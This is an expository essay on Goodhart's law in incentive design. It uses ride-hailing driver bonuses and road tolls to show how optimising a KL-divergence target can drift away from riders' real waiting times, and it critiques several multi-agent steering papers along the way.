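# Goodhart's law in incentive design: the risks of steering agents toward a target distribution

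## Incentive designers, proxies and Goodhart's law

Incentive design changes what self-interested agents gain or lose from their choices, so that their joint behaviour comes closer to what the designer wants. The agents can be commuters, households on an electricity grid, or taxi drivers. For example, a ride-hailing platform wants its riders to have short waits, which depend on where the free cars are. The drivers are freelancers who choose where to park and cruise, so the platform cannot order them across town. Instead, it pays bonuses meant to spread the cars over the city in proportion to predicted demand.

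Lyft, the American ride-hailing company, pays such bonuses on a large scale. Ong, Freund and Crapis (2021), in *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms*, describe a system that shows drivers a zone on their map with a fixed bonus attached. A driver qualifies for the bonus by entering the zone and receives it after completing the next ride. In live tests, pickup times fell by 1.1% and bookings rose by about 0.5%, which for Lyft means tens of millions of dollars a year. Drivers at Uber, Lyft's larger rival, also respond to a map of high-fare areas. An outage once hid this map from some of Uber's drivers in ten cities. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018), in *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, used the difference in behaviour to estimate that seeing the map explains between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves.

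### The aim, the proxy and the payments

In the taxi case, the real aim is short waits. These are awkward to optimise directly, partly because the worst failures leave no record. Riders who have learned that no car ever comes stop opening the app, and their neighbourhood then appears to have little demand. The platform does receive car positions continuously, so the designer optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. Here the proxy is how closely the distribution of free cars matches the distribution of predicted demand. The payments are the lever, the only part of the arrangement that the designer sets directly.

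Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, distinguishes proxies that cover only some of the features that matter from correlated proxies, which measure something else entirely and are chosen because it seems to move together with the aim. The match between cars and demand is largely a correlated proxy, since no rider cares about it for its own sake. It can still be useful because, as Neth points out, people can use a proxy to make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure.

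Choosing a proxy takes some care. Lyft's system maximises bookings rather than closeness to a target distribution, and Ong and colleagues exclude from those bookings the surge markup, the extra that riders pay when cars are scarce. If the markup were included, an evening when drivers were badly mismatched with riders could score well because prices were extreme.

### Why selfish drivers cluster

Platforms have reason to spend money on incentives because drivers chasing fares often don't end up where riders need them. The idea of a Nash equilibrium helps explain why. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines it using lists of strategies, with one strategy for each player. One list "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first list earns that player the most possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself.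 For taxis, this means that no driver can earn more by changing where he works while the others carry on as before. An equilibrium need not be good for riders, or even for drivers as a group.

Ghili and Kumar (2021), in *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness*, explain how cars are distributed in such an equilibrium. In their model, drivers lose time between fares waiting for a request and then driving to the pickup. More cars in a neighbourhood mean a longer wait for each request, which spreads drivers out roughly in proportion to demand. But more cars also mean that the nearest one is closer to any given rider, so pickups get shorter, which draws drivers together. If fares are the same everywhere, dense areas therefore end up with a larger share of cars than of demand. This concentration reinforces itself, because each driver who leaves a thinly served district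 lengthens pickups for the drivers who stay but does not experience those delays.

Ghili and Kumar tested this in New York. Nobody can observe the rides that failed to happen, so they used the fact that people who travel somewhere usually travel back. If a company brings many riders into a district and takes few out, some of those riders probably could not get one of its cars for the return. Data on Uber, Lyft and Via from July 2017 to December 2019 fit the model. Districts with fewer arrivals per square mile also had fewer departures per arrival. The gap was wider for the smaller companies, whose cars are spread more thinly.

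It is less certain that real drivers reach an equilibrium at all. *Drivers Learn City-scale Dynamic Equilibrium* (Zhang and Ghanem, 2020) examined 870 million New York taxi trips by more than 50,000 drivers and found that a Nash equilibrium explains well where drivers search for passengers. New drivers adopted the pattern within a year. Ong and colleagues doubt that anything similar happens with surge prices, because drivers cannot see what other drivers are doing and the prices change every few minutes. Both can be right, because drivers have hundreds of evenings to learn where to find passengers but only minutes to work out how many others are heading for the same bonus.

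### A city with four zones

An invented city with four zones illustrates the proxy. The platform predicts that 40% of requests will come from zone 1, the dense centre, 30% from zone 2, 20% from zone 3 and 10% from zone 4, the sprawling edge. These shares are the target distribution, Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If the platform doesn't intervene, 55 of the 100 free taxis work in zone 1, 30 in zone 2, 10 in zone 3 and 5 in zone 4, so the actual distribution is P = (0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05).

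Suppose drivers can expect the same hourly earnings in every zone at these numbers, and one more car in any zone would earn no more than that. Drivers in zone 1 wait longer for requests but have short drives to pick up riders, while drivers in zone 4 get requests quickly but have a long drive to each pickup. No driver gains by moving, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though riders at the edge have half the cars their share of demand warrants.

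To put one number on the mismatch, the designer can use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the measure that Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, propose for a firm with freelance taxis. Its definition is

KL(P||Q) = Σ P log(P/Q),

where the sum runs over the zones. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One way to read the formula is to pick a free taxi at random, work out how over-supplied its zone is (the ratio P/Q), take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over all the taxis. For the four zones the arithmetic goes like this:

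| Zone | Actual share P | Target share Q | P/Q | P log(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.375 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.500 | −0.069 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.500 | −0.035 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.071 |

The under-supplied zones contribute negative terms, but the sum is never negative, and it equals zero only when every zone has exactly its target share. To get from 0.071 to zero, the platform has to move 15 drivers out of the centre, ten to zone 3 and five to zone 4. At an equilibrium, none of these drivers would gain by moving without pay, so the platform offers bonuses. The 0.071 describes only shares of cars, and how it relates to waiting times depends on facts that the formula leaves out. Later sections use the same city and target.

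### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart's objection to monetary targets can also be raised against a proxy like this one. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. Many instead targeted growth in the money supply, which had moved fairly predictably with incomes and prices.

Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, describes an example from his time at the Bank of England. In 1970, the Bank's economists estimated how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for dropping direct limits on bank lending and controlling the money supply through interest rates alone. The new system began in 1971, and within two years broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, was growing far faster than the estimates predicted. Goodhart attributes much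 of this to the change of system itself. Banks were now free to compete, and they bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing their loans. The estimates for narrow money continued to hold. Across the developed countries, he recalls, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its guide.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, in a footnote. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, notes that the best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her version is catchier and also stronger.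 Goodhart's leaves room for a proxy that keeps tracking the aim for a while, or up to a point, and where that point lies matters a good deal to an incentive designer.

Neither wording explains why the link breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. (Mathematical versions of the law came later and need a section of their own.)

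The *regressional* effect is the mildest and the hardest to escape. It arises when the proxy equals the real aim plus noise, because choosing the option with the best score then selects partly for lucky noise. If the aim and the noise vary equally and follow bell curves, half of the winner's apparent lead is, on average, luck. A platform that tries fifty bonus schedules for one evening each and keeps the one with the closest match to the target distribution will find that waits improve less than the match suggested, though the chosen schedule is still likely to be better than an average one.

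*Extremal* effects arise when optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which people observed the link between proxy and aim. A closer match may go with shorter waits on ordinary evenings, yet a nearly perfect match may require so much shuttling between zones that many of the "free" cars are in transit and of little use. Lyft had a similar problem with a different proxy. Its first system steered drivers using the value of one additional car at each location, and Ong and colleagues report that this figure was accurate for small changes. But the value drops steeply once the cars at a location match the requests there, and the system was moving many drivers at once. Bonuses tied to the figure overran the budget by as much as fifteen times, and Lyft had to withdraw the product from a major city.

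In the *causal* case, the designer relies on a correlation between the proxy and the goal, and intervening on the proxy breaks it. Light traffic gives a city both a good spread of cars and short waits. If a platform pays drivers to spread out on a congested evening, the spread can move closer to the target while waits stay the same, because the traffic is still heavy. This can happen without bad luck or extreme values.

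The *adversarial* effect requires agents with goals of their own. A driver who receives a bonus for being in zone 4 can sit there, count as supply, and decline every request that involves a long pickup. "Adversarial" is a strong word for this, since the driver may bear the platform no ill will and simply be acting on the exact terms of the offer. Platforms are aware of this problem. For example, under the terms in Lyft's *Reach your earnings goals faster with Turbo*, a driver loses the bonus by going offline, cancelling or missing the next ride.

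Manheim and Garrabrant add that the four categories often occur together. Lyft's overspending was arguably causal as well as extremal, since the company's own steering changed the value of a car. The categories are more useful for working out what went wrong than for sorting cases.

### Where the match and the waits can part

When a designer pays drivers to reduce KL(P||Q), any of five design choices can stop the score from tracking riders' waiting times. One is the distance measure. KL divergence compares shares zone by zone without accounting for the distances between zones, so a surplus car two streets from the riders who need it counts the same as one across the river.

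The target distribution, Q, is also a proxy. It is a forecast of demand, and a forecast built from past requests will be too low wherever riders have given up requesting rides. Even a perfect forecast may be the wrong target. Ghili and Kumar show that the platform itself does best with some skew towards dense areas, because long pickups waste its drivers' time too.

If the budget runs out after eight of the fifteen drivers have moved, the score will have improved, but the eight cheapest moves may not be the ones that shorten the longest waits.

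The designer also needs a model of the agents to predict what a bonus will do. A payment tuned on simulated drivers who always reach equilibrium may work quite differently on real drivers, who have perhaps ten minutes to decide and only the information on a phone screen.

Finally, paying people to correct a shortage can make a shortage more valuable to those who can cause one.

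## How a designer modifies rewards to reach a target distribution

To move 15 drivers out of zone 1, the platform must choose bonuses before it knows how drivers will respond. A bonus in zone 4 attracts drivers only until the zone fills up, and each driver who goes there changes what the others can earn. Mguni and colleagues propose searching for the right bonuses in a simulation, so that real drivers see only the final set. Simulated drivers learn to earn as much as they can under a trial set of bonuses, the designer scores the distribution they settle into, and an optimisation algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next set.

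### The designer's objective

The simulation is a Markov game, a standard model of several agents who make repeated decisions. At each step the system is in some state, such as the positions of all the taxis at a given hour. Every agent chooses an action and receives a reward, which can depend on the others' actions. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and everyone's actions. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It tries to maximise its total expected reward, with later rewards counting for less.

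The designer adds a reward modifier, Θ, to each agent's intrinsic reward, R:

modified reward = R + Θ(state, own action, others' actions, w).

The designer chooses w, a list of numbers. For the four-zone city, it could be four hourly bonuses, one per zone, with negative values as tolls. The designer cannot change R, which for a taxi driver might be fares minus fuel, but needs a good estimate of it because the simulated drivers act on it. The modifier depends on what a driver does, not on what he would have done without it, so a bonus for zone 4 also goes to the five drivers who were already there.

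The designer then chooses w to maximise

J = E[R_ID − λΨ],

where R_ID is the designer's own reward, Ψ is the total paid to the agents, and λ sets how heavily payments count against the result. Mguni and colleagues also define a stricter condition, weak budget balance, under which the tolls must at least cover the bonuses.

A *trajectory-targeted* designer cares about the states the agents pass through. The taxi firm is an example, and its R_ID is the KL divergence between the distributions of taxis and predicted demand, summed over time. A *welfare-targeted* designer cares about the agents' own total rewards, like a traffic manager who wants everyone's journey to be short.

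This difference is important for Goodhart's law. A commuter's reward in the traffic model is the negative of his travel time, so the traffic manager's real aim is in the simulation and the designer can optimise it directly. The taxi model doesn't include riders as agents or measure anyone's waiting time. Making the taxi firm welfare-targeted wouldn't fix this, because the only welfare in its model is the drivers'. Even the traffic manager's measure of welfare can be inflated, because Mguni and colleagues add up the agents' *modified* rewards, which include the designer's payments. With λ = 0, a designer could raise measured welfare just by handing out money. Setting λ near 1 roughly cancels this effect, since each dollar then counts once for the result and once against it.

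For the taxi firm, λ is harder to interpret because it sets how many nats of divergence a dollar is worth. The firm can hardly choose that rate without knowing how a lower divergence affects waiting times, which the proxy was meant to make unnecessary.

The printed objective also has the wrong sign. The designer maximises J, but Mguni and colleagues write the taxi firm's reward as the KL divergence without a minus sign. Taken literally, this rewards the designer for moving taxis as far as possible from the target distribution. It is clearly a slip, because the divergence falls in their experiments.

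### A loop inside a loop

The designer chooses w but not the agents' behaviour, which must be a Nash equilibrium of the game that w creates. This makes the task a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation has another as its constraint. Such problems are usually too hard to solve with algebra because the objective can have many peaks and the solutions that satisfy the constraint can lie in disconnected regions.

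The method therefore works by trial. Suppose the designer starts with bonuses of 0, 0, 4 and 6 dollars an hour for the four zones. In the inner loop, simulated drivers learn by multi-agent reinforcement learning. They start with initial policies, drive around, estimate from experience how much each choice earns in the long run, and adjust their policies towards the better choices. After enough rounds the policies should stop changing, and the designer computes J from the resulting distribution of cars.

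The outer loop then picks new bonuses by Bayesian optimisation. The algorithm starts with a broad prior over how J depends on w and updates it after every score. It then tries the w with the highest expected improvement, which is the amount by which w might beat the best score so far, averaged over the remaining uncertainty. This is sensible when each score takes a lot of computation, and here each one requires a full run of the inner loop.

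The designer might save time by adjusting the incentives while the agents are still learning. Mguni and colleagues avoid this because each side would be learning while the other changes, with no general guarantee that either settles. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that works for some games. At each iteration, the designer and the agents each take one step, and the designer estimates the effect of the incentives as though the agents' current behaviour were already an equilibrium. The estimate is biased at first, but if the agents' steps are large enough relative to the designer's, both converge to the right answer.

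Their proof covers games with only one equilibrium. If there are several, as Liu and colleagues point out, it is difficult to say which one predicts what the agents will do. The same problem affects the double loop. The simulated drivers may settle into one equilibrium and the real drivers into another, and the score describes only the first. (Other errors in the simulated agents come up in a later section.)

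### Why the method needs a potential game

The inner loop is useful only if learning agents settle into stable behavior, which they fail to do in many games. Mguni and colleagues restrict their method to potential games, a class in which the agents do settle.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard definition of a potential game. A game is a potential game if there is a single function φ of all players' strategies such that, whenever one player changes strategy and the others do not, φ changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Players who each consider only their own payoff therefore act as if they were all trying to increase φ.

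The four-zone city is an example, provided that a driver's earnings in a zone depend only on how many cars are there. In this case, φ is a sum over the zones. Zone 1 contributes what one car would earn there alone, plus what each car would earn if there were two, and so on up to the current 55. The other zones contribute in the same way. When a driver leaves zone 1 for zone 4, φ loses the term for 55 cars in zone 1 and gains the term for six cars in zone 4. The difference is exactly the driver's change in earnings, so every profitable move raises φ. There are finitely many ways to arrange 100 cars, so if drivers move one at a time, and only when they would earn more, they must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium.

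*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends this to games that unfold over time. In a Markov potential game, when one agent changes its whole policy, the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's long-run reward. The paper proves that if every agent independently improves its policy in small steps, the group gets within ε of a Nash equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², or 1/ε⁶ if the agents must estimate their gains from samples. There can be several equilibria, and they can give an agent different rewards.

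### Bonuses that break the potential

The designer's bonuses change the game the drivers are playing, and the method works only if the new game also has a potential. Mguni and colleagues state as a lemma that it always does. In their short proof, they add Θ to the old potential and treat the sum as the new one.

Adding Θ to the potential φ works if every agent receives the same payment, because a change in Θ is then the same no matter who caused it. It also works for a flat bonus by zone. A bonus of five dollars an hour in zone 4 adds five dollars to φ for each car there, so a driver who enters or leaves the zone changes φ by exactly what he gains or loses. But Θ generally differs between agents, and then there is no single value to add to φ.

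Candogan and colleagues show that potential games form a linear subspace of the space of all games, so adding or subtracting two of them gives another. If the original game has a potential, the modified game therefore has one only if the payments, taken as a game by themselves, also have one. The lemma is missing this condition. They also show that any game splits into a potential part, a part that has no effect on anyone's choices, and a "harmonic" part in which the players' preferences form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, which is purely harmonic.

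A bonus scheme can have this circular structure. Suppose that three zones lie in a ring and that two drivers earn the same in all of them. The platform then pays ten dollars to a driver who is one zone clockwise of the other. A driver who is not collecting the bonus can always collect it by moving, so no pair of positions is stable, although every pair was stable before the bonus. The game no longer has a potential, even though the payment rule is additive and identical for both drivers, as the lemma requires.

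No platform would pay that bonus, but a more plausible one also fails to give the game an exact potential. If the payment in zone 4 rises with the number of cars in zone 1, a driver who enters zone 1 raises pay in zone 4, but a driver who enters zone 4 does not affect pay in zone 1. An exact potential requires these effects to be symmetric. Drivers may well settle anyway, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The damage is limited if the bonuses nearly meet the symmetry requirement. Candogan and colleagues prove that if every driver's payoff is within one dollar of his payoff in some potential game, then no driver in the actual game could gain more than two dollars by moving from an equilibrium of that potential game.

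A further problem is that the proof by Mguni and colleagues compares rewards at a single step, whereas a Markov potential game needs a potential for long-run rewards. Leonardos and colleagues construct a game with two agents and two states that has a potential in each state but none for long-run rewards. Agent A always earns 2 in state 0 and nothing in state 1, and agent B earns the reverse. Actions don't affect immediate rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the state changes whenever the two actions differ. In state 0, A wants to match B's action and stay, while B wants to differ and leave. This is in effect a game of matching pennies, in which no pair of fixed choices is stable.

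The simplest condition that rules this out is that the agents' actions do not affect the next state. Taxi drivers do not meet it, because where they drive determines where the cars will be next. The method may still work for taxis, since they might satisfy another condition, but the lemma cannot guarantee that it will, so a designer has to check whether the simulated drivers have converged.

### Even flow on the roads

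Mguni and colleagues tried the method on two simulated problems. In the first, agents send traffic through a road network from a start to a destination. Each road has a fixed cost plus a congestion cost that rises more and more steeply with traffic. A planner sets tolls that depend on the flow along a road, and tolls of this form do have a potential.

The planner's score is highest when traffic spreads evenly over a chosen set of roads. At each moment, the score is minus the square root of the sum of squared differences between each road's flow and the average flow. Even flow is a proxy, because drivers care about how long the journey takes. Under the paper's classification, this planner is trajectory-targeted, although Mguni and colleagues also report social welfare.

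*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) begins with a simple version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone slower. Two routes lead to the destination, each with one wide road and one narrow road. A wide road always takes 1 unit of time, and a narrow road takes a time equal to the share of drivers on it. When half the drivers take each route, every journey takes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 units.

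Now someone builds a link that takes no time to cross and lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. The first driver to try it needs only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Others follow, until everybody uses the link and every journey takes 2. Nobody can gain by going back, because the old routes now take 2 as well. A toll on the link worth half a unit of time would be enough to restore the original split.

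In the simulation by Mguni and colleagues, all the traffic goes through the middle link at first. The method learns to put a toll there, and the flow then divides equally. Because the network is symmetric, the most even split over the two outer routes is also the fastest, so the planner can't do well on the proxy while doing badly on travel times. If the roads differed in capacity, the planner could do well on the proxy even when travel times were poor.

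The second network, a better test, represents part of London with 8 nodes and 13 roads. After 150 evaluations of the outer loop, the method had selected three roads to toll. Mguni and colleagues found that over 6,000 rounds of learning, social welfare, the sum of all the agents' returns, was clearly higher with the tolls than without them.

This is the most informative result in the paper for anyone worried about Goodhart's law. The designer optimised for even flow, but the paper also reports welfare, which is much closer to the real aim. If even flow had been a bad proxy for this network, welfare could have stayed flat or fallen. Still, the evidence could be stronger. The axis of the welfare graph is labelled with the symbol for the designer's own reward, so readers need the text to tell that the curve isn't simply the proxy. Mguni and colleagues also don't say whether the agents' returns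 include the tolls. They describe the outcome as maximal efficiency, but the graph compares the tolls only with having no tolls. Without a comparison to the lowest possible total travel cost, the result supports the claim that the tolls improve efficiency, but not that they maximise it.

### Two thousand agents and a target

The other experiment, which is closer to the taxi problem, has 2,000 agents who choose positions on a plane. Each agent wants to be near an attractive point, dislikes crowded places, and incurs a penalty for moving that grows with the square of the distance moved. (The printed formula also has a sign error here, since it rewards distance from the attractive point, while the text describes a reward for being close.) Random noise shifts each agent a little after every move.

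Simulating 2,000 individual strategies against one another would be very slow, so Mguni and colleagues use a mean-field game, in which each agent responds to the density of the whole crowd rather than to particular rivals. The designer chooses a target distribution and a reward modifier, and the score is the KL divergence from the agents' distribution to the target.

In the one-shot version, the agents make a single choice. Without modified rewards, they form a distribution very different from the designer's target. The average divergence from the target fell almost to zero over about 200 evaluations of the outer loop, and Mguni and colleagues attribute the remainder to approximating the crowd's density with a bell curve. In the dynamic version, the target changes at each of three time steps, and the cumulative divergence also fell over about 400 evaluations. The averages come from 100 tests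 per evaluation in each of four independent runs, so the declines are unlikely to be due to chance.

This is an impressive demonstration of control. The designer moves a crowd of selfish agents to one chosen pattern, and then to another, without giving any orders. But the model contains no customers. The target distribution is just a shape on a map, and the simulation includes no waiting times, completed trips or other real aim. In the four-zone city, the equivalent result would be a fall in divergence from 0.071 to nearly zero. The divergence would fall by the same amount whether riders at the edge of town were much better off or the 15 relocated drivers were parked on the wrong side of a motorway. Unlike the London experiment, this one could not have exposed a bad proxy.

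Mguni and colleagues also leave the cost of incentives out of the objective in both experiments, although their general formula includes it as the term λΨ. A scheme that gets a hundredth of a nat closer to the target therefore scores better than another, however much more it pays out. The later paper *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) considers both how far the agents end up from the desired outcome and what the payments cost, but leaves a limit on the incentive budget to future work.

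Widmer, Huang and He (2025) apply the same two measures to large populations whose intrinsic rewards the designer does not know and has to learn while paying the agents. The steering gap is how far the designer's utility falls short of the best achievable, and the steering cost is what the designer pays. Their paper, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, does not require agents to play an equilibrium. It assumes only that over any stretch of time an agent does nearly as well as it could have done with the best single policy. They prove that the total gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average gap shrinks towards zero. They prove the same for the total cost in excess of a reference scheme that pays just enough to make the desired behaviour an equilibrium.

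These guarantees are stronger than those of Mguni and colleagues and require less knowledge of the agents. But they take the designer's utility as given. Widmer and colleagues allow any sufficiently smooth function of the crowd's distribution, so the proof holds equally well for a function that has little to do with what the designer wants.

### A target computed from the real aim

Carissimo and colleagues use the Braess network with the link in place. Their target distribution is the division of drivers among the three possible routes that makes the average journey as short as possible, which puts half the drivers on each outer route and nobody on the link.

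They also steer agents without money. Their agents are Q-learners, a simple kind of reinforcement learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest value. Before each journey, a recommender system shows every agent a signal. The agent learns a separate row of the table for each signal, so the recommender can choose which row the agent uses. A constant signal has no effect because the agent always uses the same row. A well-timed signal can make the agent try the link when it is congested and therefore undervalue it.

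The recommender's formal reward is the negative KL divergence from the drivers' distribution to the target. Finding the policy that maximises this reward is impractical because the number of possible sets of tables grows exponentially with the number of agents. Carissimo and colleagues therefore wrote a heuristic that assigns signals according to which routes are still short of drivers, and they report its results as travel times.

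The simulations used 100 to 900 learners over 10,000 steps, with results averaged over 40 runs per setting. With 93 different signals, the average journey time came very close to the optimum of 1.5. With only three signals, the heuristic did about as well as no recommendations, and random signals did worst. Even without recommendations, the learners did better than the equilibrium time of 2 because they never fully settled on the link.

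The success depends on a recommender that can read every agent's table, and Carissimo and colleagues themselves call such a recommender "God-like". In runs where the three signals named the three routes, they also measured trust by counting how often the recommended route was the one the agent had learned to prefer on seeing that signal. The heuristic that shortened journeys most scored poorly on this measure. When a version of it made trustworthy recommendations where possible, it generally shortened journeys less.

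If the designer computes the target from the real aim, a perfect score means that the aim is met, but a near miss can score as badly as a much worse outcome. If a share c of drivers takes the link and the rest divide equally, the latency formulas give an average journey of 1.5 + c²/2. With 1% of drivers on the link, the average is 1.50005, a delay no one would notice. But because the target share for the link is zero, the KL formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, as it is when every driver takes the link and the average journey lasts 2.

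## What KL divergence rewards and what it ignores

A designer can learn something about where the taxis are from a low KL divergence. This is easiest to see with a second measure, total variation distance, which is half the sum of |P − Q| over the zones. It equals the share of the fleet that would have to change zones to match the target. For the four-zone city without bonuses, it is 0.15, because 15 of the 100 drivers would have to move.

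Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, reviews the standard link between the two measures, Pinsker's inequality:

total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

If the KL divergence is 0.02, at most √(0.02/2), or 10%, of the taxis are in the wrong zone. This bound holds for any number of zones and any target distribution.

### What a low score guarantees

To prove the bound, we put the over-supplied zones in one group and the rest in another. Combining zones this way can never raise the divergence. For two groups, calculus shows that the divergence is at least 2(p − q)², where p and q are the actual and target shares of the first group. The difference p − q is exactly the total variation distance. In the four-zone city, only zone 1 is over-supplied, so the divergence must be at least 2 × 0.15² = 0.045, and its actual value is 0.071.

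Pinsker's inequality is most useful when KL is low. Canonne points out that it is uninformative once KL exceeds 2, because its bound is then above 1, the maximum possible total variation. If all the taxis drove to zone 4, KL would be log 10 = 2.30, and Pinsker's inequality would put the share of misplaced taxis at no more than 107%. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), gives a limit of 95%, and the true share is 90%.

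A high score is harder to interpret because a few misplaced agents can produce it, as the 1% of drivers on the link do in the Braess network.

Total variation also limits how far the platform can fall short of some of its real aims. Suppose a free taxi is worth between $0 and $20 an hour to the platform, depending only on its zone. With a KL of 0.02, the average value of a taxi is within $2, or 10% of that range, of its average at the target. A divergence close to zero is therefore a good sign if the target is right and the aim depends only on the shares of taxis and changes smoothly with them.

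The divergence may have to be very close to zero, though, before it guarantees that a small zone is near its target. Suppose bonuses change the number of taxis in the four zones from 55, 30, 10 and 5 to 42, 32, 21 and 5. The divergence falls by about three-quarters, from 0.071 to 0.017, but riders at the edge still have five taxis. The designer would notice this by checking each zone, but an optimisation algorithm that receives only the total divergence can't detect it.

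### A zone with no taxis

Suppose the platform must choose between two bonus schemes. The first empties zone 4 and spreads its taxis over the other zones in proportion to demand, so that P = (0.444, 0.333, 0.222, 0). The second sends too many drivers outwards, so that P = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2). The second scheme keeps taxis in every zone, but its divergence is 0.122, compared with 0.105 for the first. A platform that minimises KL(P||Q) would therefore choose the first scheme and leave zone 4 without taxis.

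This happens because the formula averages over taxis, and an empty zone has none. Its term is 0 log 0, which counts as zero. The empty zone affects the score only through the other zones, which now have 1/0.9 times their target shares, so the KL is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. In general, if zones with a share s of total demand have no taxis, the KL is at least −log(1 − s), which is roughly s when s is small. A KL of 0.02 can therefore occur when zones with about 2% of demand have no taxis.

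The reversed divergence, KL(Q||P), is the average, over all riders, of the logarithm of how under-supplied each rider's zone is. It is infinite if any rider is in a zone with no drivers. The second scheme scores 0.127, so a designer who used KL(Q||P) would choose it.

Machine-learning researchers often fit an adjustable distribution to a fixed one, and they have names for the two directions of KL divergence. They call the direction with the adjustable distribution first, here KL(P||Q), reverse or "mode-seeking", and they call KL(Q||P) forward or "mass-covering". Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls them "exclusive" and "inclusive" respectively. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) gives the conditions under which each is finite. For taxis, KL(P||Q) is finite only if there is some demand wherever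 there are taxis, while KL(Q||P) is finite only if there are taxis wherever there is demand. Mguni and colleagues propose KL(P||Q), which therefore prohibits sending a taxi where nobody wants one but allows a district full of riders to have no taxis.

*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, derives the same penalty for a model that can imitate only one component of a mixture. The divergence is −log of that component's weight, plus any error in imitating the component. For a taxi platform, the score would be −log of the service area's share of demand plus the mismatch inside that area, with no separate term for the people outside it.

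This doesn't mean that minimising KL(P||Q) normally leads to empty zones. When a small share of the fleet moves from zone j to zone i, the divergence changes at the rate

log(P_i/Q_i) − log(P_j/Q_j),

and this goes to minus infinity as zone i empties. The first taxis sent to a deserted zone are therefore extremely valuable to the score. If the platform starts with the abandoned edge and sends 1% of the fleet there, the divergence falls from 0.105 to 0.071. The last 1% needed to reach the target lowers it by only 0.0006. A designer who could set the shares freely would never leave a zone with demand completely empty.

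*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021), which studies both directions of KL divergence in reinforcement learning, notes that minimizing either one gives the same solution whenever the adjustable distribution can match the target exactly. Pinsker's inequality also holds in both directions, so a low divergence in either one limits how far any outcome can be under-covered. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, presents this limit as an advantage of the forward direction, but a low enough KL(P||Q) also rules out an empty zone. To rule out an empty zone 4, KL(P||Q) has to be below 0.105.

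The designer will abandon a zone only if some obstacle prevents moving taxis a little at a time. One such obstacle is that taxis come in whole numbers. With only four taxis, putting one in each zone gives a divergence of 0.122, and so does putting two in zone 1, one each in zones 2 and 3, and none in the edge zone. When the fleet is large and the other zones are close to their targets, sending a zone its first taxi lowers the divergence only if the zone's target is more than 1/e (about 0.37) of a taxi. This rarely matters for four big zones, but it could matter a lot at night in a city divided into hundreds of small ones.

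Fixed costs are another obstacle. If drivers will work at the edge only when the platform has built a charging station there, the first taxi is expensive however much it would improve the score. (How costs determine which zones lose out is a matter for the section on budgets.)

The obstacle can also be that the designer's payments can produce only some distributions. Suppose two towns 30 km apart account for 60% and 40% of demand, and the platform can only pay drivers to gather around a single point. Serving just the larger town gives a divergence of −log 0.6 = 0.51, and serving just the smaller one gives 0.92. Drivers spread around the midpoint would mostly be in fields with almost no demand, which would make KL(P||Q) much larger. A platform minimising KL(P||Q) would therefore serve the larger town and leave the other without taxis.

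### Small bonuses in a nearly empty zone

The steep pull towards an empty zone is also less helpful than it looks, because the designer sets bonuses and not shares. Suppose each zone's share of drivers is proportional to the exponential of its attractiveness, a common model of choice, and that a bonus raises attractiveness. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the derivatives of both divergences for a model of this kind. For zone i, they are

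P_i (log(P_i/Q_i) − KL(P||Q)) for KL(P||Q), and

P_i − Q_i for KL(Q||P).

In the first expression, the logarithm becomes very large as the zone empties, but P_i shrinks faster, so their product goes to zero. If zone 4 has 0.1% of the drivers and the others are distributed in proportion to demand, the derivative is about −0.005, while for KL(Q||P) it is −0.099, about twenty times as strong. A designer who adjusts bonuses in small steps to reduce KL(P||Q) would see almost no benefit from paying slightly more in a deserted zone, because hardly anyone responds, and might stop there. Bayesian optimisation, which Mguni and colleagues use, can try a much larger bonus, so it is less likely to get stuck.

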